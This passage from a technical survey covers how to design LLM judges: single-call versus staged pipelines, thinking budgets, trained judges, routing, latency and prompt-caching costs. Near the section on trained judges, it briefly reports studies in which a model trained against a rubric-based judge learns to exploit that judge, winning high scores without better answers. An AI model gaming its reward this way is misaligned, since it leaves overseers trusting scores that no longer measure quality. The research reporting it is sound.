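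The inequality applies to judges only in a limited way. Many pipelines give the pupil's answer to every call, so the last call loses no information. The inequality also describes what a perfect reader could learn from the text, whereas a real model may overlook something in it. Tran and Kiela tested this second limit by corrupting the model's input. When they replaced 30% of the tokens at random, the single call still did better than a sequential pipeline, but at 70% the pipeline did better. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single call's lead without reversing it. A pipeline might therefore help a judge with a badly garbled transcript, but there is less reason to use one when the transcript only contains distractions.

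The main experiment used four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-30B, on two sets of questions. The researchers also tested a single call with ordered stages: identify ambiguities, propose interpretations, evaluate them and choose one, then answer. The table shows average accuracy.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One call | One call with ordered stages | Sequential pipeline | Debate | Several answers, best one chosen |
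|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 33.7% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.4% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The pipelines led only at 100 tokens, which left too little room for useful reasoning in any design. At 1,000 tokens, the single call beat the sequential pipeline by an average of 3.9 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the harder question set, exactly one of the two designs was right on 196 questions, and the single call was right on 124 of those (McNemar's test, p < 0.001).

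The budgets were upper limits, and the designs used different amounts of them. On those 196 questions, the sequential pipeline generated about twice as many thinking tokens as the single call. It also considered more candidate answers, which sometimes led it to the right one but more often made it drift from the question. The single call did better with fewer thinking tokens, so the imbalance doesn't explain its lead. Debate was the strongest pipeline overall, and it often beat the single call with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions.

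The column for ordered stages comes closest to isolating the effect of stages within one response, because the model, question, number of calls and budget stay the same. At 10,000 tokens, the stages made almost no difference on average, but that average combines gains and losses. With 2,000 tokens on the harder question set, they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 33.4% to 36.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 41.2% to 44.9%, while Qwen3-30B fell from 27.1% to 23.9%. On the easier set, both Gemini models did slightly worse with the stages. Tran and Kiela attribute the gains to the extra instructions counteracting Gemini's tendency to stop well short of its budget. If so, the stages helped by making the model think for longer, and another instruction with the same effect might have worked as well.

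Even this comparison tests the effect of having stages, not the effect of their order. The aspect procedures in REIFE and the two-call proof grader mainly change where the judge does its work, and comparative prompting needs a reference answer, which plain scoring does not. To isolate the effect of order, a researcher would give the same judge the same stages in two orders, such as evidence before criteria and criteria before evidence, and check both sets of results against human grades.

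## Reasoning models and thinking budgets

A reasoning model is a model trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. A judge built on one deliberates before it writes the first visible stage, so it may have settled on a score before the staged response begins. If t is this earlier chain of thought, the judge draws its score from

P(s | x, t, r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄)

A judge that doesn't reason first has no t, and anything it works out in words has to appear in r₁ to r₄.

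When a reasoning model receives the five-stage prompt about floating ice, the instructions are in its context before it starts to think, so they may guide its thinking. The model may list the pupil's claims and check each one because the prompt tells it to. It may also do this unprompted, in which case the visible stages repeat work it has already done. Or it may reach a score of 2 in some other way and use the stages only to format its report. A tester with access to the hidden reasoning could apply the truncation test described earlier, forcing a score as soon as the thinking ends, to see whether the visible stages still affect the score.

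A model's thinking budget is the amount of reasoning it may use before it answers. Some services let developers set the budget in tokens, and others offer effort levels such as low, medium and high.

### Turning thinking on and off

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench with thinking on and off. They used the same prompt content in both modes and showed the judges every pair of responses in both orders. They also tried to improve the non-thinking judges by adding a written rubric, worked examples or a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or by combining several answers. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations relative to the plain prompt, averaged over the four categories.

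| Setup | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| Several answers combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2 |
| Written rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4 |
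| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

Thinking raised accuracy by about 19 points on both the hard chat items and the reasoning items, far more than any addition to the prompt did. It also used less than a quarter of the compute that seven worked examples did, because the judge must reprocess every example with each new item.

On safety items, however, the written rubric beat thinking by 7.6 points. Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for each part of RewardBench. The safety rubrics define a proper refusal, penalize hedging and harmful detail, and warn against refusing harmless requests. A judge can't work out this policy by thinking longer, because another developer might reasonably choose a different one. The gap was larger for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose safety accuracy stayed at about 72% with thinking but rose to 84.5% with the rubric. The smallest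 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the rubric lowered its accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%.

Jayarao and colleagues show that thinking and a rubric help a judge with different things. They report only one thinking result per model, however, so their study doesn't show what happens when a judge has both. Testing the two together is the obvious next step.

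Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge harder to mislead. On a sample of 1,000 items, the researchers swapped the order of the responses or added an irrelevant cue, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one response. With thinking, the judge's average consistency across six such tests rose from 85.3% to 91.1%. Its consistency rose from 83.4% to 91.3% in the test that swapped the order, and from 73.9% to 83.5% in the test where another model had padded the worse response. The smallest gain, from 91.2% to 93.2%, came when a label attributed a response to a named system or a human expert. On hard chat items, thinking made the judge slightly less consistent under such labels.

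In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and added two harder benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. Thinking improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding, where it also required the least extra computation relative to the gain. On safety and knowledge items, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The accuracy gap between judging with and without thinking shrank as the models grew, because the larger ones were already more accurate without thinking.

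Zhang and colleagues also read individual cases to find out why. Thinking helped when the judge had to verify something, such as an intermediate step in a calculation. It was redundant when the better response was obvious, as in many questions of fact. It did harm when the judge started weighing considerations outside the question. A stage that restates the task and its criteria might prevent this, but they did not test one.

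Switching thinking off may not stop a model from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) covers more than 570,000 outputs from six models. Two other models labeled the outputs for explicit reasoning. If a judge moves its reasoning into the visible answer when thinking is off, a comparison of the two modes will understate the value of reasoning. A simple check is to count the tokens in the visible answers.

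### Staged prompts with and without thinking

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, came closest to testing staged prompts with thinking both off and on. They had a GPT model check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. They removed one fact, such as an allergy, from each note and counted how often the judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, with ties counting as half. On this measure, guessing would score 0.5.

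One of the prompts, written by an automatic optimizer, was staged. Its main instruction was to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The table compares this prompt with three other single-call prompts on 131 omissions.

| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: score the note for accuracy and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Staged: list the facts, then check each one | 0.546 | 0.669 |
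| Hand-written, with eight worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Plain, with a ready-made list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |

To see whether thinking makes stages more or less useful, subtract the effect of the stages without thinking from their effect with it:

(0.669 − 0.670) − (0.546 − 0.570) = +0.023

The result of 0.023 is well within the noise, since three runs of the plain prompt without reasoning ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. It therefore doesn't show that thinking replaces the stages, as a clearly negative result would, or that the stages need thinking to work, as a clearly positive one would. The staged prompt did no better than the plain one in either column.

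The hand-written prompt was 0.065 better than the plain prompt when the model did not use reasoning and 0.021 worse when it did, so the same calculation gives −0.086. This suggests that a reasoning model depends less on careful wording and worked examples, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

The experiment is a flawed test of stages because the limit on the judge's output rose along with its reasoning effort, from 1,024 tokens to 12,000. A consultation contained roughly 40 facts worth checking, so a judge with 1,024 tokens probably had no room to list and check them all. The optimizer had worked under the same 1,024-token limit. It kept proposing a procedure that the judge had no room to carry out, so rewriting the prompt seemed useless. Any test of a staged prompt under a tight output limit risks the same mistake.

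A controlled test would run the same judge on free-form and staged versions of the same prompt, each with thinking off and on and the same output limit, and compare all four sets of scores with human grades. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Structured reasoning in mathematics helped models such as DeepSeek-R1 most, which is encouraging, but that result comes from comparing different models rather than switching thinking on and off in the same model.

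The staged prompt had a practical advantage when the judge had a reasoning budget. The judge gave nearly all intact notes exactly 10 out of 10, so a program could flag any note that scored lower. By majority vote over three runs, this rule caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones. Without the reasoning budget, the best rule on a smaller set caught 10.3% and wrongly flagged 9.6%, about the same as flagging at random. The stages may not explain the advantage, because a Gemini judge with a plain prompt also gave intact notes top marks.

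Even with thinking, single calls scored lower than a pipeline. Fox and colleagues built one that extracts the facts from the transcript without seeing the note, then judges whether each fact is present or absent. It scored 0.786 without reasoning, compared with 0.699 for the best single call. The ready-made list of facts in the table was the same kind that the pipeline extracts, so most of the remaining difference probably comes from requiring a separate verdict on each fact instead of one overall score. A single-pass prompt could require the same verdicts in a schema, and a program could combine them.

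The pipeline's lead may be partly circular, because the researchers built the benchmark using a similar method of extracting facts from transcripts. In a blinded check, a physician sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where it and the best single-call judge disagreed, but the physician had co-written the study. Neither design handled cases where a note stated a fact twice and the researchers removed only one mention. On those pairs, every single-call prompt performed close to chance, even at high reasoning effort.

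### How much thinking is enough

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the prompt fixed. The judges read an Olympiad problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof, and their pass-or-fail verdicts were compared with a human grader's. At its default setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof and agreed with the grader on 84.0% of 200 proofs. At its high setting, it used about 10,400 tokens per proof and again agreed on 84.0%. Ten verdicts differed between the two settings, but the high setting gained as many agreements with the grader as it lost.

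GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 72% at minimal effort and 84% at its highest effort on a different sample of 200 proofs. About 68.5% of those proofs were fails, so at minimal effort the judge barely beat one that fails every proof. The 12-point gain is too large to be variation between runs, since four runs of this judge at the highest setting on Gemini's sample ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%. The two results are compatible if a judge needs a certain amount of reasoning to check a proof and gains nothing from more. Gemini's default may already have exceeded that amount, while GPT-OSS-120B's minimal effort fell short of it.

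Easier tasks may need very little reasoning. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent reasoning models decide whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions were correct. The judges were given the correct answers, so they mostly had to compare two answers rather than solve the questions. Each model was tested at low and medium effort with three levels of prompt detail, which made 60 designs. Average accuracy was 96.5%. Changing the effort level shifted accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points and changed 2.0% of the verdicts.

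The longest and most detailed of the three prompts included a step-by-step reasoning procedure, so comparing the prompts also partially tests stages in reasoning models. More detail hardly changed accuracy but made the judges stricter. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of their errors were wrong answers accepted, compared with 52.4% with the longest. Each prompt produced about 21 errors, so the number of wrong answers accepted fell from roughly 17 to 11, while the number of right answers rejected rose by a similar amount. The pattern was much the same at both effort levels, so extra thinking did not make the judges less sensitive to the prompt.

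The longest prompt also added classification principles and more examples, and any of these could have caused the change. Thinking was never fully off. The test was also unlikely to show much benefit in accuracy, because all 60 designs agreed on 429 of the 600 items, and the researchers used the judges' own consensus as the correct label wherever at least 90% of the designs agreed. People labeled the other 47 items, on which changing the effort altered 13.5% of verdicts but moved average accuracy by only 0.3 points.

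Rao and Callison-Burch's conclusions about rubric judges did not change with higher effort or a more expensive model from the same maker. The more expensive models repeated many of the same errors.

Extra thinking can also help with one judgment and hurt another in the same response. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on recordings of AI agents carrying out long computer tasks. For each step, the judge had to say which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress toward it and whether the step completed it. The judge read the whole recording and answered in a single request. The study ran three sizes of GPT-5.6 at six effort levels. The table gives macro-F1, a measure of agreement with human labels that weights "yes" and "no" answers equally. A perfect score is 100, and people scored between 91.6 and 98.4 on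 the four judgments.

| Judge | Effort | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Mean of all four judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | None | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 74.8 |
| | Low | 65.9 | 65.2 | 86.8 | 78.4 |
| | Maximum | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | None | 65.2 | 67.6 | 82.8 | 77.2 |
| | Low | 66.0 | 61.3 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| | Maximum | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 80.9 |
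| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | None | 58.9 | 53.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| | Low | 54.0 | 46.4 | 87.0 | 70.6 |
| | Maximum | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 75.7 |

Judgments of completion improved greatly with effort, by 26.5 points for Sol, but judgments of feasibility got worse for the two larger models. People marked 15.3% of the subgoals as infeasible, while Sol marked fewer as effort increased, from 9.7% without reasoning to 5.1% at maximum effort. A developer who looked only at the mean would miss this decline and choose the highest setting even for a judge meant mainly to identify impossible tasks.

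All three judges assessed progress less accurately at low effort than with no reasoning, and Terra and Luna also had lower means. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small thinking budget cuts the model's reasoning short, which can't happen when the model doesn't reason explicitly. Effort levels are therefore worth testing separately, since a result at "low" doesn't show whether "none" or "maximum" would do better.

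### Sending only some items to a reasoning judge

Since thinking helps with some items and not others, a program called a router can decide for each item whether the judge should think. The simplest router sends mathematics and code to the reasoning mode and everything else to the cheaper one. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a router to make this choice from the question and the two responses. It solves the problem

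maximize E[r(z, a)] subject to E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

Here z is the item, a is the chosen mode, r is 1 if that mode's verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, c is its cost, and C is the average budget per item.

Suppose a verdict takes 1 unit of compute without thinking and 5 units with it, and the budget is 2 units per item. The router can then send a quarter of the items to the reasoning mode, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. If a quarter of the training items were mathematics problems, it might learn to send exactly those. But if half the items are mathematics problems after deployment, the same rule uses 3 units per item and exceeds the budget.

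To guard against such shifts, their method, called RACER, trains the router for the worst mix of items within a set distance of the training data. It does this by giving difficult items more weight:

weight for accuracy ∝ exp((r̄ − rᵢ) / τ)

weight for cost ∝ exp((cᵢ − c̄) / τ)

The bars denote averages, and τ controls how strongly the method favors difficult items. With τ = 0.5, an item the chosen mode got wrong counts e², or about 7.4, times as much as one it got right. The cost formula similarly gives expensive items more weight, so the router learns to stay within budget even when such items become common. In experiments where the test items differed from the training items, RACER balanced accuracy and cost better than the other routers Zhang and colleagues tried.

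Routing between the two modes can improve accuracy only on items where exactly one mode is right, and only if the router can identify those items in advance. As models improve, the two modes give the same verdict more often, which leaves fewer items where routing can help. A router that also chose between prompts might gain more. The results of Jayarao and colleagues would support sending safety items to a prompt with a detailed policy and mathematics items to a judge in thinking mode.

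### Judges trained to reason in stages

Developers can also train a judge to produce stages, so that it doesn't depend on the prompt to ask for them. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a judge called EvalPlanner to write an evaluation plan, carry it out and then give a verdict. They created its training data as follows:

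1. A model reads an instruction and writes five evaluation plans. It doesn't see the responses to be judged.
2. For each plan, the model receives two responses, one known to be better, and carries out the plan eight times, four in each order of the responses.
3. The researchers train the model on some of the attempts that reached the right verdict.
4. They then train it to prefer successful attempts to unsuccessful ones, and repeat this step with new items and attempts from the improved model.

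In one published example of EvalPlanner's judging, the instruction is to extract a restaurant's name and type from a short description. EvalPlanner's plan is to check that both attributes are present and accurate and that the response adds nothing else. One response also gives the location and price range, so EvalPlanner chooses the other. The plan lists the type as "French pub", and EvalPlanner marks both responses down for writing only "pub". This standard is arguably too strict. It doesn't affect the choice here because it applies equally to both responses, but it shows how a flaw in the plan can carry over into its execution.

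EvalPlanner was trained on plans that a model wrote without seeing the responses being judged. At inference, however, its prompt already contains the responses when it starts to plan, so a persuasive response could affect the plan.

The ablations, which remove or replace parts of a method to see what each contributes, used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, on RewardBench:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
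| No training | 84.0% |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 86.2% |
| Trained on plans, executions and verdicts | 86.8% |
| The same, then trained to prefer successful attempts | 90.5% |
| Plans limited to a list of criteria | 83.9% |
| Plans limited to verification questions | 84.8% |

Training the judge to write a plan and carry it out raised its score by only 0.6 points over training it on verdicts alone. The larger gain came from training the judge to prefer successful attempts. Judges trained with either kind of restricted plan did worse than those trained on verdicts alone, so a fixed type of plan may be worse than no plan. Saha and colleagues did not use the same method to train a judge on free chains of thought, so the table doesn't show whether dividing the reasoning into a plan and an execution matters.

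*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an ablation that comes closer to removing the stages. The judge first classifies the task as "reasoning" or "chat", in effect routing it within a single response. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and then compares both responses with its solution. For a chat task, it writes a rubric, weights each criterion and justifies its choices, then uses the rubric to compare the responses. In both cases, it supports its evaluation with quotations or summaries before naming a winner.

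The researchers trained the judge mainly with reinforcement learning on labeled pairs, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The table shows a 32-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy as they added each component.

| Version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 95.8% | 74.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.5% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
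| + rubric or own solution first | 93.0% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| + sorting the task first | 92.3% | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| + learning from stronger models' reasoning | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

Reinforcement learning added 3.7 points on average, and the two sets of stages together added 1.3. The stages helped most on safety and reasoning items, by 1.9 points each. The whole gain on reasoning items appeared when the judge sorted tasks first, perhaps because sorting determines when it solves the problem and when it writes a rubric. A second training run could noticeably change the 1.3-point average gain, so the result is modest evidence that stages help a judge that has already learned to reason.

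Chen and colleagues also trained and tested a 14-billion-parameter version of the judge at five thinking budgets from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and its average performance on three benchmarks rose clearly as the budget increased. They retrained the model for each budget, so it had learned to use the tokens available. Raising the budget of a model that is already trained may bring a smaller gain, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro on proofs.

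Training can also produce stages as a by-product. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges, with rewards based on verdicts that a program can check. The judges learned to outline criteria, compare the responses with a reference answer they had written themselves, and re-examine whether the responses were correct. These steps are close to the stages that prompt writers had chosen by hand. If a recent reasoning model has learned to take the same steps, most of a staged prompt will be redundant.

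Later work has focused more on where the criteria come from. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) surveys judges that write their own principles before writing a critique, such as DeepSeek-GRM, and others that use rubrics from people or other models. It warns that a model trained to score well with such a judge may exploit gaps in the rubric, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer.

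*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested whether a good rubric could protect a judge that doesn't reason from being exploited. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a rubric for each instruction. A judge based on Qwen3-14B used these rubrics during its own training and then when scoring answers to train a second model. The second model still learned to exploit the judge. Its answers earned high scores from the judge, but gpt-oss-120b, which served as the standard of quality, did not give them similarly high scores.

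## Latency and cost

A judge's response time has three parts: getting the request to the service and waiting for a free machine, reading the input, and writing the answer. Writing is slower than reading because the model produces output one token at a time but can process many input tokens at once.

If a design makes its calls one after another, the total time is

T = Σₖ (h + Iₖ / r + Oₖ / w)

Here h is the overhead of each request in seconds, Iₖ and Oₖ are the numbers of input and output tokens in call k, and r and w are the numbers of tokens the model reads and writes per second. If the calls run in parallel, the total is the time of the slowest call instead of the sum.

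### One pass, five turns and five parallel calls

Suppose a judge receives 6,000 tokens of input and writes five stages of 200 tokens each. Each request adds 0.5 seconds of overhead, and the model reads 10,000 tokens per second and writes 100 tokens per second. These are illustrative round numbers, not measurements of a real model. The table omits the short instruction in each new message.

| Arrangement | Overhead | Reading | Writing | Total time | Input tokens processed |
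|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 10.0 s | 11.1 s | 6,000 |
| Five turns of a conversation | 2.5 s | 3.2 s | 10.0 s | 15.7 s | 32,000 |
| Five independent calls in parallel | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 2.0 s | 3.1 s | 30,000 |

The conversation uses 32,000 input tokens because each turn includes the original input and all the earlier replies. The first turn has 6,000 input tokens, the second has 6,200, and so on up to 6,800. One pass is therefore faster than a conversation but slower than parallel calls.

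Parallel calls work only if the stages don't depend on each other. Five separate criteria can run in parallel, but the five stages of the ice prompt can't, because the judge has to make its rulings before it can weigh them. A final call could read the results of the five parallel calls and write another 200 tokens to reconcile them. The total would be 6.3 seconds, still faster than one pass.

OpenAI's *Latency optimization* also recommends putting sequential steps in one prompt and running independent steps in parallel. It estimates that halving the output may cut latency by about half, while halving the prompt may save only 1–5%. In the example, halving the output of the single pass saves 5 seconds, and halving its input saves 0.3 seconds. Each 200-token stage adds 2 seconds to a single pass, so a stage that doesn't improve agreement with human graders is worth removing. Hidden reasoning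 also counts as output, so 2,000 tokens of it would add 20 seconds to a single pass, far more than the difference between one pass and five turns.

The limit a developer sets on output length can also affect speed. Microsoft's *Performance and latency* recommends setting it as low as possible, because a higher limit can slow a request even when it doesn't lengthen the response. But the response to a staged prompt needs room for every stage, so it is safer to set the limit slightly above the longest responses seen in testing.

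### Measured timings

The overhead of a request can be larger than the half second in the example. *Our Own Jev* (2026) timed two judges that return a typed decision in a single step without writing any analysis. The smaller judge needed 2.9 minutes of server time for 1,000 judgments, but sending the requests one by one took 18.1 minutes in total. The overhead was therefore about 0.9 seconds per request, and about 1.0 second for the larger judge. Processing several requests together and running the program closer to the server would remove most of this delay. Without those changes, a five-turn conversation would incur it five times.

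Burleigh (2025), in *Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation*, compared judging all criteria in one response with judging them in parallel calls. The judge scored answers to MT-Bench questions on six criteria, such as accuracy and depth, and analyzed each criterion before scoring it. Splitting the six criteria into parallel calls reduced median latency by about 38%.

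The six parallel calls saved less time than they would have if they had only divided the work of the single response, because the median total output rose from 518 tokens to 1,270, or about 210 per call, and the program had to wait for the slowest call. The median input rose from 807 tokens to 2,751. If output costs five times as much as input, as it does on Anthropic's current models, the parallel version costs about 2.7 times as much. Burleigh did not test accuracy, so the extra analysis may or may not have improved the scores.

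An item judged with parallel calls isn't finished until the slowest call returns, and response times vary widely. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) timed judges that returned a verdict and probabilities without an explanation. GPT-6 Astra's median response time was 1.89 seconds, but 5% of its responses took longer than 3.86 seconds. If slow responses occur independently, about 23% of items judged with five parallel calls would take longer than 3.86 seconds.

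Rao and Callison-Burch recorded how long judges took to grade a text on a whole rubric in one response. Across the seven mostly graded panels, the median ranged from 4.0 to 6.6 seconds for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 4.9 to 15.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 6.5 to 30.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the learner essays, a tenth of DeepSeek's responses took more than about 127 seconds. The researchers don't compare these times with those of separate calls, because they used different numbers of concurrent requests in the two setups.

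None of these experiments timed the same judge both in one pass and in a conversation. The formula suggests the conversation will be slower if the judge writes the same amount in both.

### Prompt caching

Prompt caching lets a service reuse its processing of an earlier request's opening text when a new request begins with the same text. It doesn't change how the model generates its answer, so it affects a judge's cost and speed but not its reliability.

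Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and documentation from OpenAI and Google Cloud give the following prices for late 2026, as percentages of the normal input price. The minimum lengths for Google's models come from the Gemini API documentation.

| Service | Reading cached input | Storing input in the cache | Minimum length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10% on most models, 5% on Claude Opus 5.5, 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2 | 125% for five minutes, 200% for an hour | 512 on the newest models, up to 4,096 on some older ones |
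| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | 10% on most models, 5% on GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | 125% for 30 minutes, 250% for 12 hours | 1,024 |
| Google, automatic caching | 10% | 100% | 4,096 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2,048 on Gemini 2.5 |

Storing text usually costs extra, so caching saves money only if a later request reuses the text. OpenAI calculates that using the same text in two requests costs 1.35 times the price of processing it once, compared with 2 times without caching. For ten requests, the cost is 2.15 times that price with caching and 10 times without.

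Applying Claude Opus 5.5's prices to the earlier illustration shows how much caching can save. The model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with cached input at $0.20 and five-minute storage at $5. Grading 1,000 items would cost:

| Arrangement | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | $44 | $44 |
| Five turns | $148 | $59 |
| Five parallel calls | $140 | $55 |

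Caching removes about 86% of the conversation's extra cost over a single pass. If reading cached text takes almost no time, caching also cuts the conversation's time from 15.7 seconds to about 13.2. The conversation is still about two seconds slower than a single pass because its four additional requests add overhead.

Anthropic makes cached text available only once the first response has started, so a program running the five calls in parallel has to send one, wait for its response to begin and then send the other four. That raises the total time from 3.1 to about 3.6 seconds. If the program sends all five at once with caching on, Anthropic charges the storage price for each call and none can reuse the text, so the cost rises to $170.

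The text that requests share must also come first and match exactly. In Rao and Callison-Burch's separate calls, each request gave the criterion before the text to be graded, so Luna's provider could reuse the general instructions at the start but charged in full for the graded text in all but three requests. It also charged the 25% storage premium on nearly all of the input that wasn't reused, which made the graded text cost more than it would have without caching. Putting the text first and the criterion last would have let later calls about the same text reuse it. OpenAI also lets developers mark where caching should stop, so they don't pay to store text that no later request will use.

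Gemini's reported cached-token count was zero in both arrangements. Its requests were probably too short to cache, averaging about 2,200 tokens with one criterion and 3,600 with the whole rubric. Google requires at least 4,096 tokens for caching on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a slightly older model. The ice prompt is only a few hundred tokens, too short for caching on any of these services, but resending it costs very little.

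Several choices that can help a judge also interfere with caching:

- If a program shortens the judge's earlier replies between turns, it changes the text from that point on, and the service has to process everything after the change again.
- On Anthropic's service, changing a model's thinking settings between calls invalidates the cached messages. A pipeline that uses thinking only for its last stage may therefore pay full price to read the item again.
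- If a person reviews the judge's findings between turns, the cached text may expire. Anthropic's default lifetime is five minutes from the start of the last request that used the text, including the time the model spent writing.

A single-pass judge can also use caching when it applies the same rubric to many items. OpenAI describes a judge that decides whether users were satisfied with a chatbot. Its prompt puts the rubric and scored examples first and the conversation last. About 70% of its input tokens came from the cache. If cached tokens are billed at 10% of the normal input price, this cuts the input bill by about 63%, not counting the occasional cost of storing the shared text again.

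### Rate limits and large jobs

Parallel calls save time when someone is waiting for one result, but they may not help a developer who has thousands of items to grade and can send only a fixed number of requests at a time. In the illustration, a single pass occupies one request slot for 11.1 seconds per item. Five parallel calls occupy five slots for 3.1 seconds each, or 15.5 seconds in total. With ten slots always in use, 1,000 items take about 18.5 minutes in single passes, 25.8 minutes as separate calls and 26.2 minutes as conversations.

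Services also limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute. According to OpenAI, a request that exceeds its limits returns an error, so the program has to slow down or try again. With a limit of 40,000 tokens per minute, the example judge could grade about 5.7 items per minute in one pass but only 1.3 with separate calls. Cached tokens don't count toward the limit on Anthropic's service, but they do on OpenAI's, where caching lowers the bill without allowing more requests.

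Limits on tokens per minute can slow a judge down considerably, as in an early example from *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to grade answers to questions about driving videos. Grading took more than 13 minutes without written reasoning and more than 50 with it. The version with reasoning took three turns, in which GPT-4 proposed a way to check answers, assessed the answer and then graded it. Both versions sent many requests at once, up to a limit of 40,000 tokens per minute. If both runs used the full limit throughout, the longer one took almost four times as long because it used almost four times as many tokens. The times are therefore a poor measure of how quickly GPT-4 produced each grade. The reasoning raised accuracy only from 90.6% to 91.2%.

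If nobody needs the results immediately, a developer can use a cheaper service that processes requests later, such as the Batch API mentioned in OpenAI's *Cost optimization*. Single-pass prompts and independent criteria suit batching well because all the requests can be sent together. A five-turn conversation would need five successive batches because each request after the first has to include the previous reply.

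### Retries

When a program can't read a judge's reply, it has to request another. If a fraction f of replies are unreadable and failures are independent, the average number of attempts is 1 / (1 − f). With 5% unreadable replies, the average time for one pass rises from 11.1 to about 11.7 seconds. An item that fails once takes 22.2 seconds, so some users wait much longer than the average.

If one turn of a five-turn conversation fails, the program can repeat only that turn, which takes about three seconds. If each turn fails 5% of the time, about 23% of conversations need at least one retry. Parallel calls fail just as often, and one retry doubles their total time from 3.1 to 6.2 seconds.

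A failed request also loses more verdicts when one response covers the whole rubric. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, DeepSeek lost 24 verdicts to five failed whole-rubric requests, but only nine to nine failed separate calls. Four of the five whole-rubric failures ran for a long time and returned nothing. A shorter time limit would allow an earlier retry, but it could cut off slow responses that would have succeeded.

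### Stopping early

A program can save time and money by ending the conversation as soon as the verdict is clear. A blank answer, for example, doesn't need to be checked against every criterion. In the illustration, a conversation that stops after two turns takes 6.2 seconds. It would have to stop there on about 49% of items to be faster on average than a single pass.

A single-pass judge can also stop early. Its prompt can include an instruction to skip the remaining stages once it finds a disqualifying fault, or to write a marker that makes the software end the response. This removes most of the multi-turn conversation's advantage, though it relies on the judge to recognize when to stop.

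Another approach is to start the full grading at the same time as a quick check and cancel the grading if the check settles the verdict. OpenAI calls this speculative execution. It avoids delaying items that need full grading, but it wastes some tokens on items that the check settles.

Li and colleagues tested a cascade that stops early on easy items. The classifier Jev first compares the two responses in both orders. If Jev is confident, the cascade accepts its verdict, and otherwise GPT-6 decides. On 1,610 pairs, the cascade sent 31% to GPT-6, was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. In a live run on 510 of these pairs, its median time was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 alone.

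The median makes the cascade look faster than it is for difficult items, which have to wait for both judges. If the first judge takes t₁ seconds, the second takes t₂ and a share p of items needs both, the average time is

t₁ + p × t₂

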